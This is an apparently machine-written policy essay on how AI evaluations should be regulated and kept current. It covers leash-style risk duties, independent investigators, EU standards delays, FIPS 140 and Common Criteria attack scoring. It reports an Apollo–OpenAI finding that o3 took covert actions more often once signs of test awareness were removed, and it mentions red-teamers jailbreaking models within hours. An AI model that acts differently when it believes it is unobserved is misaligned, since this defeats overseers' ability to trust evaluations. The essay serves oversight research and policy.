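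In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, argue for management-based regulation of AI. They say guardrails work because roads don't move, but developers keep taking AI to places where no regulator has put up a rail. A leash lets a dog explore, but it protects other people only while someone holds it. They conclude that the law should require companies to manage their systems throughout development and use.

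A company would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, set up protective procedures, and keep checking and revising them. The law could require red-teaming without saying which attacks to try. Regulators could inspect the records and the training data, and outside auditors could review the plan. For more dangerous systems, regulators might demand more frequent monitoring or insist on approving the plan.

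One reason to prefer a duty to identify and manage risks is that the developer usually knows more than the regulator. A company could ignore the tester's observation about backup servers under the fixed network test, but the duty would require the company to follow it up, and a record showing that it had not would be evidence against it.

Coglianese and Crum also think that fixed rules can defeat their own purpose. A ban on using race as a variable is meant to prevent discrimination, but a model can pick up much the same information from postcodes, and the ban may stop developers from checking whether it has. As an example of a problem that a duty might help catch, they cite the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not settle on what she was. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety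 plan might have asked for more testing at night.

They support their case with evidence from other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food companies had to adopt safety plans. Both findings are encouraging, but Coglianese and Crum say such results are never guaranteed. Pollution and food poisoning are also common enough for researchers to count cases and see whether the planning worked. With rare AI disasters, there may be nothing to count until it is too late.

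Coglianese and Crum's leash approach allows some fixed rules. They would accept requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis line, because the danger and the remedy are both clear. Regulators could also test an AI braking system the same way as any other brakes. Coglianese and Crum object to uniform tests as the main way of regulating models that people use for thousands of different purposes.

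*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) found that nearly all AI regulation in the West was already management-based, whether compulsory or voluntary. Coglianese and Crum see the same approach in Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously throughout each system's life.

Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as the ends of a scale, with each requirement free to sit at a different point on it. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while an order to test for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol is a rule. They recommend that regulators begin mostly with principles, watch closely how developers comply, and urgently build their own expertise. As knowledge grows, the requirements should probably become more like rules. The network test, for example, might start as one way of meeting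 a duty and become compulsory once people agreed that it worked.

They say openly what would change their minds, by listing seven assumptions:

- The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
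- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Anyone who rejects these assumptions may have good reason to want more rules sooner. The fourth assumption also explains why Schuett and colleagues would not simply trust companies to interpret the principles, and why they emphasize supervision so strongly.

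Critics doubt that supervision will be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is developing into a set of practices that suit large technology companies and their technical experts without reducing harm enough. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a similar problem in US federal agencies, which must track the performance of major computer systems but largely choose the measures themselves. The Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for flagging suspicious travellers and cargo was beating every target. The targets included how often the system was running and the value of the drugs it helped seize, but none measured how often it was wrong.

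### Put investigators in charge

Supporters of independent investigation think someone other than the company should do the testing, because a company can choose flattering measures under a duty and train for the test under a fixed one. They say that any test loses value once the people being tested know it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that people who know how they will be judged work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI makes the problem worse, because a model can adapt to its evaluations during training without anyone intending it, whereas a school teaches to the test only if its teachers decide to.

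Gasser and colleagues agree with the usual view that harder tests are necessary, but they expect those tests to become less valid over time too. They want every major evaluation framework to include a sunset clause, so that a benchmark becomes invalid unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. The network test, for example, might expire after a year unless reviewers found that its results still matched what attackers could do with the same model. If a regulator forgot about the test, it would expire, and a missing test is easier to notice than a useless one that remains in force.

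They also want institutions to find out why a test failed before replacing it. Warning signs include a sudden rush of near-perfect scores, closely bunched scores among the best models, and scores that rise without matching improvements in real use. Any of these might only mean that models have improved, but they might also mean that the test questions leaked into the training data, in which case new questions could fail in the same way.

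Gasser and colleagues think no single number should decide the matter. A company that sorts job applications by computer might measure how well the system finds suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it stays accurate when the applicants change. An improvement on one measure can make another worse, and a combined score would hide this. They also want several evaluators with different incentives. They point to the Hubble telescope, whose main mirror passed its checks before launch although it had the wrong shape. The checking instruments were faulty, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

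The new body that Gasser and colleagues have in mind would mainly examine the tests, and others would examine the models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains what those others would need. Apollo tests models for deception, which could help an AI system escape human control. Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can only send the model instructions and read its answers. Apollo thinks this is no longer enough for its kind of work because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. When Apollo and OpenAI removed signs of this awareness from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. They could run this experiment only because they could edit the model's reasoning.

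Apollo therefore asks for several kinds of access:

- The model's unedited reasoning, in which it may mention that it suspects a test.
- The ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards, which may reveal tendencies that safety training has hidden.
- The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These may show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't mention this.
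- Controls that suppress the model's sense of being tested, if the company has built them for its own use.

Apollo would also apply a rule of parity. Outside testers should get access equivalent to what the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that outsiders don't need it. The work could take place in isolated computing environments to protect trade secrets and security. Nobody would need to update the parity rule, because outsiders would become entitled to an equivalent whenever a company invented a better way to examine its models. But a company that examines its models badly would have to give outsiders very little access, which may be why Apollo also wants a list of minimum access.

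Apollo works with the leading AI companies and would gain from the access it proposes. Leicht saw a broader problem of this kind. Some funders of evaluation organisations also fund policy groups that want the law to require evaluations, so opponents can accuse the whole field of lobbying for its own income. Leicht proposed that evaluation companies sell a technical service, and that government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the business decide what to order from them.

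Ho and colleagues also regard independence and money as the central problems. They describe a law school that nearly signed a contract for an AI product forbidding any "test or review" of it, although the school employed experts in AI governance. The clause was removed only after last-minute negotiations. Funding is harder to secure through negotiation. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluating its programmes, even though the law requires such evaluations. A right to investigate frontier models would be of little use with so few people to carry out the investigations.

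### Whether evaluations deserve the authority of standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, think that AI evaluations should not yet be treated as standards. People increasingly talk about them as if they were, and all these proposals take this for granted. Experts have to reach consensus to set a standard, usually within a recognised body. AI evaluations mostly appear one at a time, often from the companies whose products they measure. There is little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose, so a company can pick the ones that make it look good.

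Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluation comes first and then takes the place of a standard, whereas other fields agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it. This moves authority from experts in civil rights or consumer protection to experts in AI. OpenAI, for instance, describes itself as leading the way in safety and cites its work on child safety, bias and elections. Abdu and Jacobs object that these are political and moral questions as well as technical ones, and that writing an evaluation does not make a company an expert on them.

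The invented network test has the same weakness. Someone decided that a break-in at a mid-sized company was the harm to measure, though a different group might have worried more about fraud against pensioners. Someone also decided that a model needed protections once it had a 50% chance of success. Hacking experts can measure how often the model gets in, but their expertise can't settle how much risk the public should accept.

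Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations, and they want the public interest represented in decisions about both. They think that just making evaluations look more like standards would strengthen an authority that evaluations don't yet deserve. The slow European committees meet their criteria fairly well, since they at least have procedures for consultation and consensus. Delay makes these committees a poor place to keep a hacking test up to date, but some of it comes from the deliberation that Abdu and Jacobs find missing elsewhere.

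Their doubt is a bigger problem for the other approaches. A duty to follow the state of the art could come to mean doing whatever the largest companies' evaluators happen to do. Investigators who are independent of the company may still choose which harms to look for without asking anyone who might suffer them. Gasser and colleagues partly answer this by insisting that social scientists, legal scholars and affected communities take part. Apollo's proposals cover what evaluators may see, but not who decides what they should look for.

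### Five questions that evidence could settle

**How fast do models and attacks change, compared with the rules?** If authorities could replace tests every six months, as Vanschoren suggests, little would be lost by writing a fixed test into the rules. The problem would be serious if a test went stale in months but took years to revise. The pace of change alone would not show whether to rely on companies or investigators. The case for a duty would be stronger if companies updated their tests without waiting for a complaint, but if they kept easy tests until outsiders embarrassed them, Gasser and colleagues would have the better argument.

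**How hard do testers attack when they only have to satisfy a rule?** If a skilled second team seldom broke systems that had already passed a fixed test, the test would be working. One could also compare a company's own red team with outsiders who had the same time and access. Similar findings would support Coglianese and Crum, while a large gap would support the case for independent investigators. If the gap appeared only when the outsiders had better access, it would support Apollo's demand for parity but would not show that the company's testers had been lazy.

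**What happens when developers and models know the test?** A published test remains useful if its scores predict how models do on new, secret tasks. If scores rise on the published test but not on the secret tasks, developers or models are targeting the test itself. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a worse possibility, that someone could use an automated test of the ability to build pathogens to train a model to have that ability. A legal duty doesn't remove the problem, because a company that designs its own tests knows what they contain. The case for investigators would be strongest if access to a model's internals regularly revealed dangerous behaviour that tests without such access had missed.

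**How much do the tests leave out?** If most incidents came through routes on the official list, the listed tests would need improving. If they came through other routes that companies had already identified in their own risk plans, a broad duty would have added something. If outside investigators had usually been the first to warn of the danger, that would support the case for relying on them. The record would have to include near misses, so that a regulator could find out its list was too short before a disaster happened.

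**Can an authority enforce the requirement, and does it achieve more than voluntary practice?** Supporters of fixed tests expect that a vague duty would lead to impressive paperwork and few successful enforcement cases. They would be wrong if a regulator could show that a particular company had tested badly and make it do better. The closest thing to a trial of such a duty is the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for rigorous evaluations without naming the tests. Some companies already test seriously by choice. If they kept doing so when a bad result threatened a profitable release, a law would add less, though it might still be needed for their competitors.

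Cheap automated compliance would strengthen the case for fixed tests on this last question if regulators could trust the tools. That trust may be hard to establish for the rarest dangers. To confirm with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to test it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one.

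## How fast tests go stale and how fast standards change

Vanschoren's plan to update tests every six months needs a body that can work that fast. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, took about 41 months to go from the Commission's first request to one standard with legal effect. AI models improve much faster than that, and developers already report that some of their own safety tests have become useless. But the one finished standard probably contains no test that could go stale, so 41 months is only a rough guide to how long replacing a test would take.

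### Forty-one months to one standard

The Commission made its request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It set a deadline of April 2025, but no standard was finished by then. The final text of the AI Act was not published until July 2024, so for nearly fourteen months the drafters were working towards requirements that could still change. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about significant delays. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

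The second deadline was unrealistic when it was set. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported in April 2025 that CEN and CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. Two months later the Commission replaced its request and gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explained that the work was "technically complex and novel" and needed a new deadline. By September the committee was telling national governments that the deadline was August 2026, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

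The national institutes normally vote on a European standard twice, once during a public enquiry on the draft and again on the revised text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their standards work, allowed JTC 21 to skip the second vote if the first was favourable. They also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing those drafts would then receive them for information and final comments. Two weeks earlier the boards had stopped the committee from starting projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

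Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of a standard if the second vote was skipped under the decision explained in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If an expert pointed out that a test was out of date, the institutes could publish it anyway and correct it later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but it would be under pressure to accept it because companies were waiting.

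Within days, the leaders of several AI standards asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus process, arguing that letting handpicked experts finish the drafts broke the organisations' own rules (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that some drafters expected the shortcut to do serious harm. Supporters replied that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone, which is true, but a comment is worth much less if it cannot change the text before publication. The committee's chair then took the objections into account in a plan for carrying out the decision.

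The EU also postponed the law's duties on high-risk systems. These were due to apply from August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of sixteen months and a year. The EU published the change on 24 July, nine days before the first of these duties would have applied. It attributed the delay partly to the late appointment of national authorities and partly to the late harmonised standards, although those standards are voluntary and the law is binding.

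The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 14 October 2025, and the Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026. So even a text that none of its drafters opposed took a year to go through enquiry, adoption and citation. That year is probably a better guide to how long a revision would take than the full 41 months.

The other standards are further behind. The risk management standard reached public enquiry only in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The logging standard was due to reach that stage in February 2025 but did so on 28 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. The entry lists a publication date of May 2027, three months after the Commission's June 2025 request expires. In November, the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into the standard-setting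 process without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why it took so long

In the September 2025 slides, the committee blamed the technical complexity of the work, the time it takes to build consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. The scope was also wide, since the standards have to work for software that ranks job applicants as well as software that helps run a power station. The committee also rearranged the work. In autumn 2025 it was planning a "trustworthiness framework" in two parts, the first of which covered logging, transparency and human oversight. In a later list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, each of those three subjects has its own part.

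Consensus was hard to reach partly because so many people were involved. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The drafters also had little to copy. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, the Commission wanted standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard had a different purpose and was based on a different idea of risk. It had looked like an obvious starting point for EN 18286.

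A committee that only had to replace one hacking test would avoid most of the problems of scope, but it would still need consensus and would face the novelty problem with each new test. The Commission's request makes this harder by requiring standards to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings. This need not include research that is still experimental. A hacking test is often most useful when it is only a few months old, but by then it may not yet meet this definition. Even a committee that met all its deadlines would therefore tend to choose older tests.

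Standards also arrive late in fields other than AI. According to the same newsletter, the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment. Cement changes very little from year to year, so fast-moving technology cannot fully explain the delays.

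### What EN 18286 requires

A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records that a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. EN 18286 is broad. The contents page of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the company's plan for complying with the law, managers' duties, staff competence, design, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A company that sells hiring software would need to decide, for example, who approves a new version and what happens when a customer reports that the software keeps rejecting older applicants.

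EN 18286 almost certainly does not specify a particular test of an AI system, because it is for providers of any size in any sector and no single test would suit them all. Only about one of the draft's roughly 55 pages covered verification and validation, which means checking that the system works. Article 17 of the AI Act, which the standard supports, requires providers to have testing procedures and decide how often to use them, but doesn't name the tests. Some of the other standards in preparation may be more specific, such as one on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems.

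A standard that contained an actual test would also face a harder check before citation. The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. It also tells them to prefer requirements about the product to requirements about the maker's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 had clauses on both competence and resources, which were hard to avoid because Article 17 is about how a company runs itself. A standard for red-teaming would have more difficulty passing the check, because it would depend on skilled testers making their own choices.

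EN 18286, the first standard to get through, contains very little that can go out of date. A rule that a company must keep its test results, for example, will be as useful in 2030 as it is now. But complying with the standard doesn't show whether a system is safe.

### How quickly AI tests wear out

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. About thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the Commission had asked for a standard on the day the index appeared, and drafting took as long as it did for EN 18286, the committee would now be about a third of the way through.

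The index measures paid work, not danger, and it can still be used to compare models, since the best one scores 41.3%. A test becomes stale when its score no longer helps anyone decide, either because every model gets nearly full marks or because the tasks have stopped resembling the real danger. A high score alone doesn't make a test stale. If a regulator had decided in October 2025 that any model above 20% needed closer inspection, Claude Fable 5.2 would now need it, and the rule would be working as intended.

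AISI's two estimates of how quickly models' hacking ability grows give a rough idea of how much can change between two versions of a standard. The table shows how many times longer the tasks models can complete would become if either trend continued.

| Time between versions | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
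| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |
| 41 months | 35 times | 420 times |

The bottom row is not a forecast, since few trends hold for that long, but the second row already shows a problem. If a committee took a year to approve a text that everyone already agreed on, models could handle tasks roughly three to six times as long as the ones it had agreed on. With Vanschoren's six-month updates, the tasks models can handle would roughly double in length between updates, and a committee could allow for that by including some tasks that no current model can do.

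Some developers have already run out of useful tests. In the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in February, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations, so they could no longer be used to track progress. One was Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, nearly all of which the model solved when given repeated attempts. Anthropic said it would invest in harder tests and in monitoring for misuse.

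The same thing had happened to most of Anthropic's automated tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself. The company wrote that they no longer helped rule out the level of ability at which its safety policy calls for stronger protections. It relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

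A survey is easy to adapt, because the company can ask new questions about each model and the people answering have worked with it. But it would make a very poor compliance test. The 16 people worked for the company that wanted to release the model, no outside laboratory could repeat the survey, and a regulator would have trouble proving that any respondent had answered wrongly. If insiders' judgement generally replaces saturated tests, a law that relies on the developer's own tests will constrain developers much less just as their models become more capable.

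OpenAI dealt with a similar uncertainty differently in the same month. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it said that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cyber capability but could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards for that level. A law could adopt the same default and treat a model as dangerous whenever the required test can no longer show that it isn't. This seems harsh on companies when a standards committee is to blame for the weak test, but it would give them a strong reason to help build a better one.

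### When a security patch costs a certificate

Computer security has a much longer record of what happens when a product changes faster than its certificate. FIPS 140 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules with a valid certificate. To get one, the maker pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, then NIST and its Canadian partner review the report.

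The standard has changed slowly. NIST issued the first version in 1994, the second in 2001 and the third in 2019. It published drafts of the third version in 2007 and 2009 but eventually adopted an international standard instead. The delay did less damage than a similar one would do in AI, because good encryption methods can last for decades.

A certificate applies to a particular version of a cryptographic module. If the maker changes ten lines of code to close a security hole, the new version is safer, but the laboratory hasn't tested it. NIST holds that unvalidated encryption gives no protection and that an agency should therefore treat the data as plain text. The agency can then run either the certified module with a known hole or the repaired one without a certificate.

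Certification can discourage developers from fixing known faults. OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the internet relies on, had a certified module that had passed the required tests. In 2013, two researchers found that one of the module's random-number generators did not work at all. The developers decided not to repair it, partly because changing a validated module would take considerable money and effort. The decision was unlikely to harm anyone, since the fault suggested that nobody had been using that generator.

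NIST has since created a shorter route for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities, in which the laboratory focuses on what has changed. In 2025, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US agencies, gave providers more freedom to use patched versions of validated modules. Both changes allow for the possibility that the safest version of a module is not the certified one.

The queue made things worse, because in recent years makers have commonly waited more than a year for a certificate after their laboratory had finished its work. In 2024 NIST began to issue interim certificates, which involve a lighter review and last two years instead of the usual five. NIST was late and saved time by removing some of the checking, as CEN and CENELEC did when they dropped the second vote.

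Automation has helped with part of the work. Since 2020 NIST has tested individual encryption algorithms through an automated system, in which a server sends inputs to the maker's software and compares the outputs with the correct answers. This works well because each input has a known correct answer. But people still have to review how the module stores its keys, what it does after an error and whether the documents match the design, and the queue for that review stayed long. NIST is trying to automate more of the review.

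The same split would probably appear in AI. O'Keefe and Frazier's automated compliance could make the invented network test very quick, but it would save less time in reviewing whether the red team was any good. AI models also change more often than encryption modules. If every update required a new certificate, a company might delay a safety fix to avoid the queue.

### Standards that are built to change

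Defenders of standards can reply that the law can allow changes without waiting for the next committee vote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one way to do this for medical devices that contain AI. A maker normally needs new permission before it makes a significant change to a device. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through a **predetermined change control plan**. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the maker describes its planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

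For example, the plan might let the maker of software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays retrain it on images from new scanners. The maker could release the new version without asking the FDA again, but only if that version found at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a set of X-rays kept out of training and did no worse in any age group. If the maker wanted the software to look for lung cancer as well, it would have to apply for permission in the usual way.

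The maker gains certainty only about the changes it foresaw. The FDA gives up some certainty, because it is approving versions that don't exist yet and relying on the maker to run the tests honestly. Hospitals lose a little certainty too, since two of them may be running different versions of a device with the same name. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. A change doesn't require a new conformity assessment if the provider described it at the first one.

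But these plans solve only half of the problem with AI evaluations. They let the product change while the test stays the same, and tests of general-purpose models go stale. A plan for evaluations would have to specify in advance when and how the test will change. For example, a standard could say that once models from two different companies score above 90%, an independent laboratory will bring in a harder set of tasks from a sealed reserve, and companies will have sixty days to retest.

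Under such a plan, companies would know how the next test would be introduced but not what was in it. They could no longer test a model against the final tasks months before release, and scores from different years would be hard to compare. Someone would also have to decide whether the new tasks were a fair replacement. If that decision needed the agreement of 200 people, the plan would save no time, so it would only work with a small body with the authority to decide.

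Lawmakers can also put the changeable parts of a law in an **updatable annex**. The duty stays in the main articles, and the Commission amends the details through a delegated act. The Digital Omnibus allows this for a list of the types of AI system that assessors may specialise in. The AI Act also lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk by delegated act. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Even with time for consultation, this should be faster than a European standard.

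A company that depends on an annex has to accept that a model that complies in January may not comply in June. A long transition period would soften this, but it would also keep the old test in use for longer. The Commission can also use delegated acts only for the "non-essential" parts of a law, and a company might well argue in court that a test is essential if it decides whether the company can sell its main product. If the Commission can tighten a test in a few months, it can also loosen it just as fast.

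An expiry date puts the pressure on the people who maintain the test. FIPS 140 certificates normally expire after five years, and Gasser and colleagues want AI benchmarks to lapse unless someone shows that they still work. But the replacement may be late. When the European standards were not ready, the EU postponed the duties they were meant to support. An expired test could have the same effect, because companies could reasonably argue that they cannot comply with a requirement nobody has written.

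The law should therefore say what happens if a test expires without a replacement. The best fallback is probably a general duty to test well, without the legal protection that came with the old test. The uncertainty would give companies a reason to help finish the new test on time. Under the current system, companies can get a postponement when a standard is late, so they have less reason to hurry.

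### How to find out which side is right

The first useful evidence may come from CEN and CENELEC. They have promised that when a standard skips the second vote, JTC 21 will start preparing the next version immediately after publication. Someone should measure how long those versions take to appear. If corrected versions are published within about six months, much of the case against putting tests in European standards will no longer hold. If they take two years, supporters of fixed tests will need to find another body to maintain them.

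For an AI test, the delay would run from the first credible report that the test had stopped working, such as Anthropic's on Cybench in February 2026, to the date the requirement changed. It would also help to record which part of the test became outdated. If the tasks go stale every year while the scoring rules and reporting duties last for a decade, the law could specify the rules and duties and let someone else replace the tasks.

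A stale test may also do less harm than people fear. Researchers could run the old test and its replacement on the same models and count how often the verdict changes. If it rarely changes, the delay in replacing the test did little harm, but if many models pass the old test and fail the new one, the authorities were granting legal protection to models that should not have had it.

Every faster way of updating standards gives companies less certainty, and that loss needs measuring too. A regulator that used annexes or expiry dates could publish how many models fell out of compliance in a year without having changed, and how many of those turned out to have a real safety problem.

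## How hard a compliance test attacks: lessons from security certification

An up-to-date test can still reveal very little if the people running it don't try hard. Research evaluators usually want to break what they test, because that is how they learn, while a laboratory that sells certificates has less reason to. Governments have had official schemes for testing the security of computer products since the 1980s, so there is a long record of how hard testers attack a product when the attack is part of a formal procedure. Most of those products were not AI systems, so the lessons apply only by analogy.

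### How the Common Criteria work

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in bank cards. They grew out of separate American, Canadian and European criteria, and the first version appeared in 1996, according to *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (Boswell, 2012), a talk by the technical manager of an evaluation laboratory. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) reports that 17 countries issue certificates and another 14 accept them.

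An evaluation starts with the **security target**, in which the vendor describes the product, the threats it faces and the protections it offers. The vendor can write this document from scratch or follow a **protection profile**, a set of requirements for a type of product, such as passport chips. The vendor gives the product and supporting evidence to a licensed laboratory. As *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains, these laboratories are private companies that check the evidence, run their own tests and look for vulnerabilities. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, a laboratory that finds too many problems may lose customers. The certification body has to guard against this incentive to find fewer.

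The vendor also picks an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how closely the laboratory examined the product, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of how secure the product is. A vendor can leave the awkward parts of a product out of the security target. Forum Systems, which sells security products, says on its page *EAL Certification is Dead* that vendors often did this and then advertised the high level without mentioning the narrow scope.

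How hard the evaluator attacks a product depends on the level of vulnerability analysis, which has its own scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, the evaluator searches public sources for known weaknesses and tests whether they can be exploited. At the top two levels, she methodically examines the design documents and source code for ways the product might fail, then tries to break in.

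The committee behind the invented network test could have copied how Common Criteria's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), handles the tester's freedom. Evaluators must describe their planned attacks in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, but they may also try unplanned ones if they record them. The manual even allows for an evaluator who reads a document and suddenly remembers a weakness in a similar product. According to the manual, nobody can reproduce this way of finding flaws, and only the conclusions need to be repeatable.

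### Putting a number on an attack

Someone with enough time and money can break almost any product, so a successful attack does not automatically mean that the product fails. The laboratory has to decide whether the attack was too easy for the level the vendor claimed. It does this with an attack-potential score, which adds up points for five factors. These are the main values in the Common Criteria manual:

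| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; three months 10; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

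An attack that scores 9 points or fewer requires only "Basic" attack potential. A score of 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything above 24 Beyond High. A product evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 fails if the laboratory finds a working attack worth 24 points or fewer. The threshold is 13 points at AVA_VAN.3 and 9 at the two lowest levels.

One example in the manual is a computer terminal with a numeric code. Users choose four to six digits, with no repeated digit and no runs such as 3456. In the worst case everyone picks four digits, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, or 5,026 after removing the 14 runs. The terminal locks after too many wrong guesses, so an attacker can try about 60 codes an hour. On average she needs 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. The attack scores 1 point for time and 1 for easy access. It requires no expertise, inside knowledge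 or special equipment, so the total is 2, which makes the attack Basic and means the terminal fails at every level.

The manual itself gives a total of 1 and places the attack below Basic, although its table has no such band. The error doesn't change the verdict, but if the manual misapplies its own scale to a four-digit code, the scale will probably produce disagreements about harder attacks. The manual also warns that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies.

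Even so, the score is valuable to a regulator because it specifies how strong an attacker testers should imitate without prescribing which attack to use. The requirement can therefore stay the same while the attacks change. Evaluators following the EU's Code of Practice are similarly supposed to match the abilities of likely misusers.

### An AI model on the same scale

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. Nobody has calibrated the Common Criteria table for AI models, so scoring this result shows how the table works but provides little information about the model.

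Six hours adds no points, and the testers' expertise adds 6. If they used only public information and ordinary computers, those factors add nothing. Access adds nothing if it was unlimited, or 1 point if the company might have noticed the attack and closed the account. The total is 6 or 7, which is rated Basic, and a product with that result would fail at every level.

If the attack also required confidential information from the company, its score would rise by 3 points, to 9 or 10. A score of 9 still means failure at every level, but 10 is enough to pass the two lowest, so the result would depend on whether the company might have closed an account.

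The table also doesn't reflect most of the progress AI companies have made. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time his team at the institute needed to jailbreak some models, or get past their safeguards, had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. AISI likewise found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Yet 10 minutes and 7 hours both earn zero points because both are less than a day. For a model to reach AVA_VAN.5 against one expert with a laptop, public information and unlimited access, the attack would have to take more than six months (6 + 19 = 25 points). A scale for AI would need many more steps at the bottom, and somebody would have to decide how many points each was worth.

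Smart-card evaluators already use a different version of the scale. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores the work of finding an attack separately from that of repeating it with written instructions. This suits jailbreaks, which may take an expert hours to find and a layman a minute to copy. The six-hour attack would score 7 points for discovery and perhaps 2 for repetition. A chip needs 31 points for the top rating and gets no rating with 15 or fewer.

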